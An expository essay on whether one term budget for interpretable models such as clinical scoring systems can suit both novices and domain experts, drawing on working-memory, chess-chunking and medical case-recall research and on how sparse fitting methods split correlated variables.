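# Whether one size limit for interpretable models can serve both novices and domain experts

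## What a term budget is, and who reads the model

An interpretable model is a predictive model simple enough for a person to follow from its inputs to its output. Hospitals use such models to estimate a patient's risk, and lenders use them to score applicants. Designers usually keep them simple by capping the number of parts, and many justify the cap with the psychological finding that people can hold only a handful of items in mind at once. However, that finding concerns familiar groups of items, and experts form larger groups than newcomers do. If this carries over to models, a cap that suits a patient is too tight for a physician, and no single cap serves both.

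Suppose a clinic gives a physician and a patient two scores for stroke risk. The short one has six terms: age, blood pressure, diabetes, heart failure, vascular disease and an earlier stroke. The long one has twenty, adding kidney tests, cholesterol measurements, heart-rhythm findings and some others. The patient can probably work through the short score and name most of its terms afterwards, but most of the terms in the long one will be unfamiliar. The physician may also see the long score as twenty separate items, or may group them into five or six familiar categories, such as kidney function, lipids and heart rhythm. Only experiments can show which, and the result determines whether the long score is interpretable for the physician.

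### What counts as a term

A *term* is one countable element of a model. A *term budget* is the maximum number of terms a model can have and still count as interpretable. These limits are not based on an agreed definition of interpretability. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports general agreement only that regressions, scores, rules and trees are comprehensible when they have few parameters. Designers count different elements in different kinds of models.

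A sparse linear model multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results. "Sparse" means that most of the weights are zero, and the variables with nonzero weights are the model's terms. A term budget caps the number of terms at γ, written ‖w‖₀ ≤ γ, where w is the list of weights and ‖w‖₀ is the number of nonzero weights.

A scoring system is a sparse linear model with small whole-number weights, which a person can total without a computer. CHADS₂, a score for stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), gives one point each for recent heart failure, high blood pressure, an age of 75 or more and diabetes, and two points for an earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack. That makes five terms. A panel of physicians put CHADS₂ together by hand. Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, showed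 how to learn such scores from data. Their method looks for the whole-number weights λ that minimise

error rate + C₀ × ‖λ‖₀

apart from a tiny extra penalty that only breaks ties. C₀ is a price per term: the most accuracy the method will give up to get rid of one. The designer can add a hard cap as well, for instance ten terms. Only the hard cap is a term budget.

The term count is ambiguous for rule sets. A rule set predicts "yes" if a case satisfies at least one of its rules, and each rule joins several conditions with "and". Two rules of three conditions each count as two terms if the designer counts rules and six if the designer counts conditions, and both practices exist. A decision tree has a question at each branching point and a prediction at each leaf. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, measure a tree by its number of leaves. Other designers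 limit its depth, the number of questions on the longest path. A tree of depth four can have sixteen leaves, but reaching a prediction for any one patient takes at most four questions. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) distinguishes local complexity (the one rule or path in use) from global complexity (the whole model).

A count of terms also doesn't show how much each term contains. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) includes a table of well-known clinical scores. SOFA, an intensive-care score for organ failure, has six items but a maximum total of 24, because each item has its own scale of points. The pneumonia score CURB-65 has five yes-or-no items worth one point each. This problem is greater in newer methods. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware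 Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) caps the number of "auditable" components, each of which can be a single variable, a pattern that joins several conditions, or the product of two variables.

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues tabulated no score with more than nine items, and the median checklist in their survey has five. A twenty-term score is much longer than those normally used at the bedside. Bedside scores may be short as much because physicians are in a hurry and add them up in their heads as because of the limits of memory, so their length is weak evidence about what a physician could understand.

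### Why the cap is often seven

Rudin and colleagues give the usual reason for sparsity, that people can handle only seven plus or minus two things at a time. *Toward a Fairness-Aware Scoring System for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) used this figure to limit a sepsis score to seven terms, so that medical professionals could grasp it quickly. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues cite both memory limits and existing guidelines as reasons for the "rule budget" on their checklists. All three papers cite the psychologist George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven* (1956).

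Miller drew on experiments in which people heard a list once and repeated it back. They could recall about nine binary digits, seven decimal digits, or five short English words. A word carries far more information than a digit, so if memory held a fixed amount of information, people who could recall seven decimal digits would recall only two or three words. Since they recalled five, Miller concluded that the limit is on the number of units and hardly depends on how much information each contains. He called the units chunks, and conceded that the notion was loose, since one could also describe five words as fifteen speech sounds.

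Later work lowered the number. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2001) reviewed many experiments and put the limit at three to five chunks, about four on average, when people can't rehearse or group the items. He considered Miller's seven more a rhetorical device than a measurement. Some researchers doubt that there is a fixed number at all. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes a long dispute between "slot" theories, in which memory holds about four items, and "resource" theories, in which it holds any number but each added item makes all of them less precise.

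A *chunk* is a group of elements that a particular person stores and retrieves as one unit. Cowan defines it as a group whose elements have strong links to one another and much weaker links to whatever else the person has in mind. Cowan's example is the letter string "fbicbsibmirs". A person who knows American institutions can recode it as FBI, CBS, IBM, IRS and remember four chunks, while someone who has never met those names has twelve letters to remember. The difference comes from what each person already knows, since the string and the capacity of memory are the same for both.

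### The argument for a cap that depends on the reader

The case against a single term budget has four steps.

1. The limit on working memory is a limit on chunks.
2. An expert's chunks hold more elements than a novice's.
3. The terms of a model are elements that an expert in its field can chunk.
4. How well a reader understands a model depends on how much of it the reader can hold in mind.

If all four hold, the cap in terms should rise with the reader's expertise, and designers need an *audience-relative budget*, a separate cap for each kind of reader. A rough formula gives its size:

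readable terms = chunks held × terms per chunk

| Terms per chunk | Readable terms if a person holds 4 chunks | Readable terms if a person holds 7 chunks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 14 |
| 3 | 12 | 21 |
| 5 | 20 | 35 |

For the patient in the example, each term is probably one chunk, so the six-term score fits within Miller's limit of seven chunks but exceeds Cowan's limit of four. To hold the twenty-term score, the physician needs to group about three terms per chunk under Miller's limit, or five under Cowan's. A seven-term cap for physicians, as in the sepsis score, amounts to seven chunks of one term each, which is the limit for a novice.

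Terms per chunk is an average, and real groups vary in size. If twelve of the twenty terms fall into three groups of four and the other eight belong to no group, the physician faces eleven chunks, well over either limit.

One of Miller's own examples tests the multiplication directly. The psychologist Sidney Smith practised translating binary digits into other number systems, several digits at a time. Smith could remember 12 octal digits (0 to 7), each of which stands for three binary digits, and after practice could repeat about 36 binary digits, as the formula predicts. With groups of four and five, the span levelled off near 40, short of the 48 and 60 that multiplication gives. The names for these larger groups had two digits, so a name was no longer a single item. Volunteers who had only five or ten minutes to learn the translation also improved, but less than expected. Miller's explanation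 was that the translation has to be almost automatic, or a person loses the next group while working out the last one.

Any of the four steps can be wrong even if the others are right, and the following sections test them. Even in simple recall, the number of chunks does not always set the limit. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, a paper on working memory for mixed material, describes experiments by Chen and Cowan with single words and well-learned pairs of words. When people had to reproduce a list in strict order, four pairs were about as hard as eight single words, so pairing did not help. When order did not matter, six pairs were about as easy as six single words. When silent rehearsal was blocked, people recalled about three chunks, whatever their size. The formula fits the last two results but not the first.

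Writers often link expertise to larger chunks. *The Keyhole Effect* (2026), an article on chat interfaces for data analysis, does not separate this idea from the capacity limit, and illustrates it with a chess master's view of the board, the standard experimental case. But Gobet, Lloyd-Kelly and Lane (2016), in *What's in a Name?*, point out that psychologists use "chunking" for two different processes. Smith translated digits using a deliberate, conscious trick, which a person can explain. Experts' chunking is thought to be automatic and unconscious, a by-product of long exposure to a field. Evidence that people can learn a recoding trick therefore doesn't show that a physician groups the lines of an unfamiliar score.

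Whether a reader can group a model's terms into chunks depends partly on how the designer chose them. The method of Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues discards a candidate rule that overlaps too much with one it has already kept, and it favours checklists that span separate systems of the body. Such a method tends to keep one kidney test and discard the other three. The resulting short list contains unrelated items, so a physician's ability to form larger chunks would help little.

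Step 4, the link between memory and understanding, looks the weakest to me-free inspection of the experiments themselves.

The experiments behind the figures of four and seven do not resemble reading a model. Cowan excludes experiments in which the material stays in view during recall, because people can look again and refresh their memory, but a printed score does stay in view. Cowan also excludes tasks in which people must store intermediate results along with the items, because those results take up memory, but anyone who adds up a score by hand has to keep a running total. The published limits may therefore be too strict for a reader who can look back at the page, and too generous for one who is adding up a score. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) accepts that memory suggests some limit, but holds that "how sparse?" is a question for experiments with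 actual explanations. If memory limits only what a person reads at one time, a designer could leave the whole model large and cap the size of each part, much as Rudin and colleagues suggest building a loan model out of several small ones.

### Expert in what, and reading for what

"Expert" covers people who know different things. A *domain expert* has long experience of the field the model is about, like the physician with the stroke score. A *modelling expert* is skilled in statistics or machine learning and may know nothing of medicine. A *lay reader*, or novice, has no special knowledge of the field. The modelling expert knows at a glance what a negative weight does, but has no reason to think of two kidney tests together. The physician may think of the tests together but not see at once what the weight does. *Interactivity and Transparency in Medical Risk Assessment with Supersparse Linear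 Integer Models* (2019) describes an interface for domain experts, namely medical professionals who do not specialise in machine learning. Steps 2 and 3 of the argument concern domain expertise, so a study that recruits data scientists as its "experts" does not test those steps.

Familiarity with a particular model is different from expertise in its domain. The name CURB-65 stands for the score's five terms: confusion, urea, respiratory rate, blood pressure and age 65. A clerk who knows nothing about pneumonia could learn the name in a few minutes and then remember all five terms as one item, but this wouldn't help with any other score. If doctors outperform students on a score that the doctors use every week, the comparison can't separate the effect of medical knowledge from that of practice with the score.

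The task matters as much as the reader. The limits apply most directly when readers have to recall what a model uses without looking at it. Rudin and colleagues note that some practitioners in healthcare and criminal justice have to memorise their models.

In a *simulation task*, a person follows the model to work out its output for a given input. With a scoring system on paper, the person reads one line at a time and adds up the points. Twenty lines take longer than six and allow more mistakes, but the reader never has to keep all twenty in mind at once.

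To answer a what-if question, a reader works out how the output would change if one input changed. With a scoring system, the reader needs only the points for that term, the current total and the threshold. In a decision tree, changing an input near the top moves the patient to another branch, where the reader has new questions to read.

A reader looking for errors can check a model's inputs or the model itself. Inputs are harder to check in a longer model, whoever the reader is. Rudin and colleagues cite COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, which may need more than 130 variables and whose results have suffered from typing mistakes. Spotting a fault in the model itself, such as points added for something that lowers the risk, takes knowledge of the field, so a patient could memorize a four-term score and still miss the fault.

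## Memory experiments: how experts group what they see

The first two steps of the argument concern only memory. People can hold only a limited number of chunks at once, and an expert's chunks contain more than a novice's. Psychologists have tested both claims most thoroughly on chess players. Experimenters can count the pieces in a chess position, and official ratings provide an agreed measure of each player's expertise.

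### Five seconds with a chessboard

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed chess players an unfamiliar position from a master's game, removed it after 2 to 15 seconds, and asked them to rebuild it on another board. *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998) reports that a grandmaster replaced 93% of the pieces correctly, and the weakest player, a good amateur, about half. Strong players differed from weaker ones in how much they took in at a glance. When de Groot compared how players choose a move, the strong players neither looked further ahead nor considered more moves.

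Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner real positions with 24 to 26 pieces for five seconds. On the first attempt the master replaced about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. This result alone doesn't show that masters remember in chunks, because they might just remember more single pieces. Chase and Simon also tested the players on boards with the pieces moved to random squares. There the master's lead disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. A better general memory would have helped on both kinds of board, so the master's advantage must have come from knowing the arrangements.

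Chase and Simon also needed a way to tell where one chunk ends and the next begins. They had players copy a position onto an empty board while the original stayed in view, and players could look back at it as often as they needed. Chase and Simon assumed that a player picks up one chunk per glance. Pieces placed after the same glance usually followed one another within two seconds, while a placement that required a new glance took about three seconds on average. The memory task has no glances to observe, so they used this timing instead, counting pieces placed less than two seconds apart as part of the same chunk and a longer pause as the start of a new one.

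To check this rule, they recorded whether one of two successive pieces attacked or defended the other, whether the two stood on adjacent squares, and whether they shared a colour or a type. Of all the pairs of pieces on a board, 32% have none of these relations, compared with 3% of pairs placed in quick succession and 26% of pairs separated by a longer pause. Pieces placed in quick succession were therefore usually related, while pieces separated by a pause were related only slightly more often than random pairs. Over three quarters of the master's chunks were of three familiar kinds: chains of pawns, castled kings with their surrounding pieces, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

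Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, repeated the procedure with 26 players on a computer. After they subtracted the time it takes to move a mouse, about 80% of placements within a glance took less than two seconds, compared with 1% of placements after a new glance. They also tried to define chunks without using timing, by counting a piece as part of the current chunk if it had at least two relations with the piece placed before it. The two definitions agreed on 64% to 74% of placements, depending on the task. That agreement is high enough for averages over many boards, but too low for the two-second rule to establish exactly which pieces made up a particular chunk.

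Chase and Simon expected skilled players to have larger chunks but not more of them. The master's chunks were larger, averaging 2.5 pieces against the beginner's 1.9. But the master also recalled more chunks per position, 7.7 against 5.7 for the amateur and 5.3 for the beginner. Compared with the beginner, the master had chunks about 1.3 times as large and 1.45 times as many of them. The experiment that writers usually cite for step 2 therefore supports it only in part. It also fits poorly with step 1, since the number of chunks was supposed to be the same for everyone.

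Chase and Simon offered two explanations. The master might link chunks into a larger whole, or might fill in parts of the board from knowledge of what such positions usually look like. Filling in is a problem for recall scores in general, because an expert who reconstructs a plausible position can get the same score as one who remembers the actual position. De Groot had pointed out that a person can get more than 44% of the pieces right by setting up the average position from master games.

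### The same players with real pieces and on a screen

Gobet and Simon thought the equipment had distorted the earlier count. Chase and Simon's players handled real chess pieces, and it is hard to pick up more than four or five in one hand. A player might have to place a larger chunk in two handfuls, and the pause between them would make it look like two chunks. Chase and Simon's master was also out of practice.

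Gobet and Clarkson, in *Chunks in expert memory* (2004), tested this by giving the same people both versions. The 12 players were four masters, four club players of middling strength, and four novices who knew the game but had no rating. Each player worked through 20 positions from master games and eight shuffled positions, with about 25 pieces on the board. They copied half the positions and recalled the other half after seeing them for five seconds. In each task, half the positions were on a physical board and half on a screen.

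| Group | Pieces recalled, game positions | Pieces recalled, shuffled positions | Largest chunk on screen, game positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 70.0% | 22.3% | 14.8 pieces |
| Club players | 45.0% | 16.9% | 9.0 pieces |
| Novices | 17.0% | 14.4% | 6.3 pieces |

Masters recalled about 4.1 times as much as novices from game positions and about 1.5 times as much from shuffled ones. The differences on shuffled boards were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only four people per group and four shuffled boards per person.

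Larger chunks account for only part of the factor of 4.1. In game positions, masters placed 87% of the pieces, correctly or not, and novices placed 31%, a ratio of 2.8. About 80% of the pieces masters placed were right, against 55% for novices. Multiplying 2.8 by the ratio of the two accuracies gives 4.1. Novices placed only about eight pieces per board, and nearly half of those were wrong. Their largest "chunk" of 6.3 pieces was therefore most of what they placed, and some of it was probably a quick run of guesses.

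On the screen, all three groups recalled fewer than three chunks on average. Masters placed about 22 pieces, so if nearly all were in chunks, the average chunk held at least seven. With real pieces, masters recalled 4.5 chunks and club players 4.8, and the masters' largest chunk shrank to 7.5 pieces. Recall was equally accurate with both kinds of equipment, which suggests that players remembered the same things and only placed the pieces differently.

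This fits the idea that the hand breaks up large chunks. However, Chase and Simon report that they also asked players to name the pieces aloud or write them down, and got the same results even though the players didn't have to hold any pieces. Whatever the reason, the measured size of a master's largest chunk doubled when the same people moved from a board to a screen. A figure for "elements per chunk" depends heavily on how people give their answers, so it would be a mistake to use 14.8, or even seven, from chess in the formula for readable terms.

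The number of chunks still rose somewhat with skill, even on the screen. Gobet and Clarkson call this rise significant in one passage and non-significant in another, but it was small, and they conclude that the size of the chunks produces the masters' advantage. Their counting rule complicates the comparison because it ignores single pieces. They excluded these because most pieces that players placed singly on shuffled boards were wrong. But for a novice a single piece may well be a chunk, so the rule can hide part of what a novice remembers. When Gobet and Simon added single pieces to the chunks in their own data, the total for game positions was 4.0, which is Cowan's number.

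Gobet and Clarkson examined whether masters already knew their large chunks or built them during the experiment. They used the on-screen copying task, in which players could study the position for as long as they liked. After glances of under three seconds, 67% of the masters' chunks had four or more pieces, against 41% for club players and 12% for novices. Chunk size did not increase with study time within that range, but above three seconds it did for all groups. So masters recognise many large groups almost at once, and anybody can assemble larger groups if given time. This matters for step 2 because people reading a printed page usually have more than three seconds.

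Finally, Gobet and Clarkson gave the players all the positions on paper and asked them to circle the pieces that belonged together. Masters did not circle larger groups than novices. For game positions, the circled groups averaged 3.9 pieces, while the chunks the same people used when copying averaged 9.8. Earlier experimenters had found that masters do circle larger groups, and many of Gobet and Clarkson's players were losing interest by then, so the result may be an accident. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about identifying an expert's chunks by asking. De Groot and Gobet found that masters who described a position afterwards almost never mentioned these clusters, perhaps because they take them for granted or have no words for them.

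### A limit of three chunks, or no fixed limit

In Chase and Simon's theory, a player who sees a board for five seconds keeps only a few labels in short-term memory, each pointing to a chunk already stored in long-term memory. Players who do another task before rebuilding the board should therefore forget much of it, but in several experiments they forgot little. Masters must then be storing some information in long-term memory within a few seconds, although learning just one new chunk takes about eight seconds according to the theory.

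Gobet and Simon dealt with this by extending the theory. In *template theory*, chunks that a player meets very often grow into larger structures called templates. A template has a fixed core, such as the pieces that nearly always stand on the same squares after a certain opening, and slots for the pieces that vary. Players need long practice to build a template but can fill a slot in seconds. Visual short-term memory holds only three items for masters and novices alike, but one of a master's items can be a template that covers most of the board. This would explain why the chunks on the screen were so large and so few.

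The main rival theory is *long-term working memory*, which the psychologists Ericsson and Kintsch proposed in 1995. It grew out of research on people who had trained themselves to repeat very long strings of digits. Delaney (2018) describes how they linked the digits to cues they could reproduce at the test, then used those cues to retrieve the digits. One well-known technique is to imagine the items at places along a familiar route. According to Ericsson and Kintsch, experts in many fields do something similar with the material of their field, or link it directly to what they already know. Short-term memory then has to hold only the cues, and the rest stays in long-term memory until the expert needs it.

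If template theory is right, the formula for a term budget has a constant to multiply by, though a smaller one than Miller's seven or Cowan's four. With three chunks, a physician could hold a twenty-term score only by grouping nearly seven terms per chunk. If Ericsson and Kintsch are right, the formula has no constant for experts, because they have no fixed limit within their own field. Their capacity would depend on how much they have practised storing that kind of material for that kind of task, and only testing them on it would show what it is. Neither theory predicts that a physician has an unusual memory for things outside medicine.

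Gobet and Clarkson count their low numbers of chunks as evidence for template theory and against long-term working memory. They even suggest that three may be too many, since four of their six averages for recall were around two. The evidence for template theory is fair, because the theory predicted a number in advance and the screen results came close to it. The evidence against long-term working memory is weaker because, as Gobet and Clarkson themselves note, Ericsson and Kintsch's theory is not detailed enough to predict how many chunks a player will recall. The dispute may also be narrower than it looks, since Gobet insists in *Retrieval structures and schemata*, his reply to Ericsson and Kintsch, that the two approaches share many important features.

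### Shuffled material in other fields

Some psychologists doubt that expertise depends much on recognizing small groups of pieces. They think an expert grasps the whole position, or sums it up in a general idea such as the name of an opening and its plan. Shuffling the pieces can test the two explanations, because it destroys the overall position and any plan, but a few familiar groups still appear by chance. If experts know many such groups, they should remember even shuffled positions slightly better than novices do.

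Chase and Simon found no such lead, but they had only three players. Gobet and Waters (2003), in *The role of constraints in expert memory*, tested 36 players on boards shuffled in several ways and report results in line with template theory. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, looked beyond chess, collecting 45 studies, with 55 experiments, in which people of differing skill recalled scrambled material from their own field. The material included bridge hands, musical notes, lines of code in random order and jumbled reports of hockey matches. The more expert group did better in 49 of the 55 experiments.

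Twenty-eight samples, covering 903 people, had enough data to calculate the strength of the effect. The average correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41. Sala and Gobet found signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, and correcting for this lowered the correlation to 0.29. Squaring these correlations shows that expertise is associated with about 17% of the variation in recall before the correction and about 8% after it.

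The correlation was highest in music, at 0.69, followed by games at 0.42 and programming at 0.36. It was lower and not statistically significant in sport and in a mixed group of other fields, which included chemistry and taxi drivers' memory for streets. Each of these two groups had three samples. The correlation in music was probably higher because the musical material was less random. Most of the music experiments used a few notes with only nine possible positions each, so familiar patterns were bound to occur.

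People with better working memories may be more likely to become experts, which would produce the same lead. Sala and Gobet think this can't be the whole explanation, because in many of the studies the experts were older than the novices, and working memory declines with age.

These results support a limited form of step 2. Experts in chess and other fields do have a store of small groups, but it gives them only a modest advantage on scrambled material. Most of their advantage depends on seeing the elements in familiar arrangements. Gobet and Simon mention an experiment in which they showed players mirror images of real positions, or moved the pieces across the board. Recall got worse, although every piece kept all or most of its neighbours. An expert's chunks are therefore tied to particular arrangements as well as to particular elements. Whether the terms of a fitted model come in such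 arrangements is a separate question.

### When physicians remember less than students

In chess, programming and several other fields, recall improves with expertise. But in medicine, where interpretable models are most common, advanced students who read a description of a patient and write down what they remember often recall more than either beginners or experienced physicians. Psychologists call this the *intermediate effect*.

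Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993), in *On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall*, tried to explain it. They tested 120 people in five groups of 24: laypeople (first-year students of other health professions), medical students in their second, fourth and sixth years, and specialists in internal medicine with at least two years of experience. Everyone read the same 270-word case about a young man with a high fever, shaking chills, puncture wounds in one arm and a heart murmur, who said that a cat had bitten him. The correct diagnosis was a bacterial infection of a heart valve, probably from a contaminated needle. They divided the text into 71 propositions, small statements such as "the murmur is diastolic". A third of each group read the case for three and a half minutes, a third for 75 seconds and a third for 30 seconds.

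With three and a half minutes, all three groups of medical students recalled significantly more propositions than the specialists. The specialists recalled even fewer than the laypeople, yet they made the most accurate diagnoses. With only 30 seconds, the specialists and the sixth-year students recalled the most, which is closer to the pattern in chess. Extra time helped every group of students a great deal but made no significant difference to the specialists.

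Schmidt and Boshuizen attribute this to *encapsulation*. With experience, physicians come to store many detailed facts under a few broader concepts that explain the same things. The fever, chills, sweating and fast pulse become "septic condition", which covers 26 of the 71 propositions. The specialists' written recall contained five times as many of these summaries as the sixth-year students' did. When asked to explain the illness, a fourth-year student produced 42 propositions, which covered almost every symptom, and a specialist with 11 years of experience produced ten.

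In a second experiment, 100 people from the same kinds of groups talked about what they knew of this heart infection, for either 30 seconds or three and a half minutes, and then read the case for 30 seconds. After the longer talk the medical students recalled more of the case, but the specialists did not. The specialists had produced more facts about the disease than anyone else while talking, so they still knew its details but didn't rely on them when reading.

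Part of the effect comes from the scoring. Schmidt and Boshuizen counted the propositions people wrote, so a specialist who wrote "septic condition" scored one, and a student who listed five symptoms scored five. Physicians also write brief notes about patients every day, and may have answered in the same style. Schmidt and Boshuizen consider this objection serious, but reply that the specialists' answers differed in content as well as length.

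The objection gained force when the effect failed to replicate. In *A failure to reproduce the intermediate effect in clinical case recall*, van de Wiel, Schmidt and Boshuizen (1998) gave four cases to students and specialists, with nearly the same reading times. Recall rose steadily with expertise, and shorter reading times reduced it in all groups alike. The results differed because the specialists wrote down more detail than those in the earlier experiment, which the researchers could not explain. They concluded that physicians can easily represent a case either in condensed form or in full.

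Other experiments are also divided, though most found the effect. Rikers, Schmidt and Boshuizen (2000), in *Knowledge encapsulation and the intermediate effect*, found it with neurologists who read heart and lung cases, outside their specialty. The neurologists used the largest share of summarising concepts, so physicians can apparently condense material from neighbouring fields as well. de Bruin, van de Wiel and colleagues found the effect under three different sets of instructions, some of which put the physicians under considerable pressure, and Eberhard, Klomp and colleagues (2009) found it in dentistry. But Claessen and Boshuizen (1985), in *Recall of medical information by students and doctors*, saw no significant difference between groups in the amount recalled, although the 1993 paper lists their study among those that show the effect. Verkoeijen, Rikers and colleagues (2004), in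 *Case representation by medical experts, intermediates and novices for laboratory data*, call their results only partly consistent with encapsulation and recommend testing it with a method other than free recall.

The amount that physicians recall is thus an unstable measure, but the finding that they summarise more than students do is firmer. This finding raises a difficulty for step 2 that chess does not. Smith, in Miller's example, could turn each octal digit back into exactly three binary digits, and a chess master can turn a chunk back into pieces on squares, with some mistakes. But "septic condition" fits many patients, and a physician who remembers only that phrase can't recover from it that this patient's pulse was 124 and his blood pressure 110 over 40. General medical knowledge can supply what is typical of the condition, but not the details on the page.

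A physician who reads a risk score could lose detail in the same way. Someone who has stored four of its terms as "kidney function" may be able to explain what the score is about but not which tests it uses, where the cut-offs lie or how many points each test adds. Working out a patient's total or answering a what-if question requires those details, so it would be wrong to count this reader as remembering all four terms. How much detail a physician keeps seems to depend partly on the purpose of reading. In *Inducing Expertise Shifts in Clinical Case*, Wimmers, Schmidt and colleagues (2005) gave instructions that encouraged a more detailed analysis of the case. The experts' recall changed, but the novices' and intermediates' recall did not.

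## Theory: when the terms of a model can form chunks for an expert

The memory experiments used material that experts had seen in similar form thousands of times, such as positions from master games or descriptions of patients. By contrast, a physician may know every variable in a newly fitted risk score but never have seen them combined that way. Step 3 of the argument is that experts can chunk the terms anyway, and step 4 is that readers understand a model better when they can hold more of it in mind. Whether either is true depends on how the terms relate to one another and on what the reader has to do with the model.

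### What an expert already knows about a new model

Chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are shuffled. Similarly, experts can group a model's terms into a chunk only if the terms go together in their field. A physician can group creatinine and urea because both are waste products that the kidneys remove from the blood, and physicians are used to reading the two results side by side. Creatinine and postcode have no such connection, so a physician has to remember them as two items even if both predict the outcome well.

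Familiar variables still come with unfamiliar weights and cut-offs. A physician can chunk the variables' names and usually the directions of their effects, but not the sizes of their weights. High creatinine is a bad sign, so it should add to the risk, and remembering its direction takes no extra memory. But the physician can't tell from medical training whether it is worth two points or three in a particular score, because that depends on the data and on the other variables in the model.

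Designers can reduce this problem by making the weights more regular. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (Shiina, Ikeda and Takano, 2026) mentions checklists in which every condition counts one point for or against. A reader who remembers the conditions in such a checklist has almost nothing else to learn. A score could also give the same points to all findings of one kind, for instance two for each kidney finding and three for each heart finding. Such restrictions can reduce accuracy because they leave the algorithm fewer weights to choose from.

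The form of the model may also matter. In *Fairer Software Made Easier (using "Keys")*, Menzies, Peng and Lustosa (2021) follow an older theory that an expert's long-term memory contains many small rules of the form "when you see this, do that". They conclude that people best understand models made of small fragments. As an example, they contrast a linear formula with five properties of a car with two conditions that pick out good cars: at most four cylinders and a particular region of origin. If they are right, a weighted sum may be hard to chunk even when every variable is familiar, because experts don't store their knowledge as sums. However, they didn't test this on readers, and physicians are well practiced with sums such as CHADS₂.

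### How variable selection breaks up familiar groups

An expert can group related terms only if the fitting method keeps them, and many methods don't. The lasso, a common way to fit sparse linear models, penalizes the total size of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. Statisticians had long noticed that the lasso tends to keep only one of several closely correlated variables. Faletto and Bien (2022) proved this for a simple case in *Cluster Stability Selection*.

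In this setup, the outcome depends on a hidden quantity and on a separate variable with a weaker effect. The data contain two equally good measurements of the hidden quantity, each with a little noise. As the lasso's penalty falls, variables enter the model one at a time. One of the two measurements enters first, and either is equally likely to do so. The separate variable enters next, because the second measurement adds little once the first is in the model. The proof requires a large sample, very little noise, and a hidden quantity whose effect is neither too weak nor too strong.

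Kidney function is a hidden quantity of this kind, and creatinine and urea are two noisy measurements of it. A lasso score will therefore tend to include one kidney test, one measure of the heart and one of the lungs. Each term is then a separate chunk for both the physician and the patient, so the formula for readable terms gives them the same size limit. The physician also knows that creatinine reflects kidney function, which makes the score more meaningful to them but doesn't make a longer score easier to hold in mind.

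A hard cap on terms has a similar effect, because a second kidney test that mostly repeats the first uses a slot that could go to a test of another organ. A designer who tests the resulting lists on physicians may find that they can handle no more terms than patients can, and conclude that the tight cap was right for everyone.

The choice among correlated variables is also unstable. With ten equally good measurements, the lasso selects each one in only about a tenth of samples. Faletto and Bien simulated this with 200 cases and 100 variables, ten of which measured the same hidden quantity. Many variables with weaker effects entered the model more consistently than those ten. A method that keeps only the most consistently selected variables can therefore drop the whole group. Because of this instability, two hospitals, or one hospital in different years, may get scores that use different kidney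 tests, and a physician who has learned one score then has to learn part of the other.

Some methods keep related variables together. Faletto and Bien replace a group by a weighted average of its members, which becomes a single term. Shiina and colleagues let the designer divide the variables into groups and cap the number of groups instead of the number of variables:

z₁ + z₂ + … + z_q ≤ θ

Here q is the number of groups, z is 1 for a group the score uses and 0 for a group it doesn't, and θ is the cap. If the score uses a group, any variable in that group can have points. In Shiina and colleagues' scores, a group is one question with its possible answers, so four age bands count once. The mathematics also allows a designer to make "kidney" a group, and a cap of four could then allow twelve terms or more. But that cap would suit only readers who see the kidney tests as one thing. Shiina and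 colleagues checked their scores for accuracy and against knowledge of the field, but did not test them on readers.

A designer can also group variables after fitting the model, without changing it. In *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025) measure the importance of such groups in models that add up a separate curve for each variable. Their fitting method splits a shared effect evenly between correlated variables, so all of them stay in the model but each looks weaker than it would alone. To measure a group's importance, they add up its members' contributions for each case, take the absolute value of the sum, and average over all cases. When they gave the model a variable and an exact copy of it, the pair was twice as important as either one.

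The same measure can reveal groups that a reader should not treat as a unit. For example, old age raises the risk of many diseases and enough medication lowers it, but older people also take more medication. When two closely correlated variables have opposite effects, their contributions nearly cancel, and the pair is less important than either variable alone. A physician who stored such a pair as one chunk that "raises the risk" would be wrong about one of the two variables. So even terms that belong together in the field can make a poor chunk if they have opposite effects in the model.

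### A twelve-term score in four groups

Suppose a designer avoids all these problems and produces the following hospital risk score, invented for illustration. Each finding is present or absent, and a total of ten or more means high risk.

| Group | Findings and points |
|---|---|
| Kidney | raised creatinine 2, raised urea 1, low urine output 3 |
| Circulation | low blood pressure 3, fast pulse 1, raised lactate 2 |
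| Breathing | fast breathing 1, low blood oxygen 3, fluid on the lungs 2 |
| General state | age 75 or over 2, confusion 4, low body temperature 1 |

A physician can describe what this score measures in four chunks, which fits Cowan's limit but is one more than template theory allows. A lay reader will probably see that fast breathing and low blood oxygen belong together, but creatinine, urea and lactate will be unfamiliar words. Physicians may not all form the same groups. Low urine output can be a sign of failing circulation as well as of failing kidneys, and an intensive care specialist may group it with circulation. The four groups would also help a physician notice omissions, such as the lack of a term for the liver.

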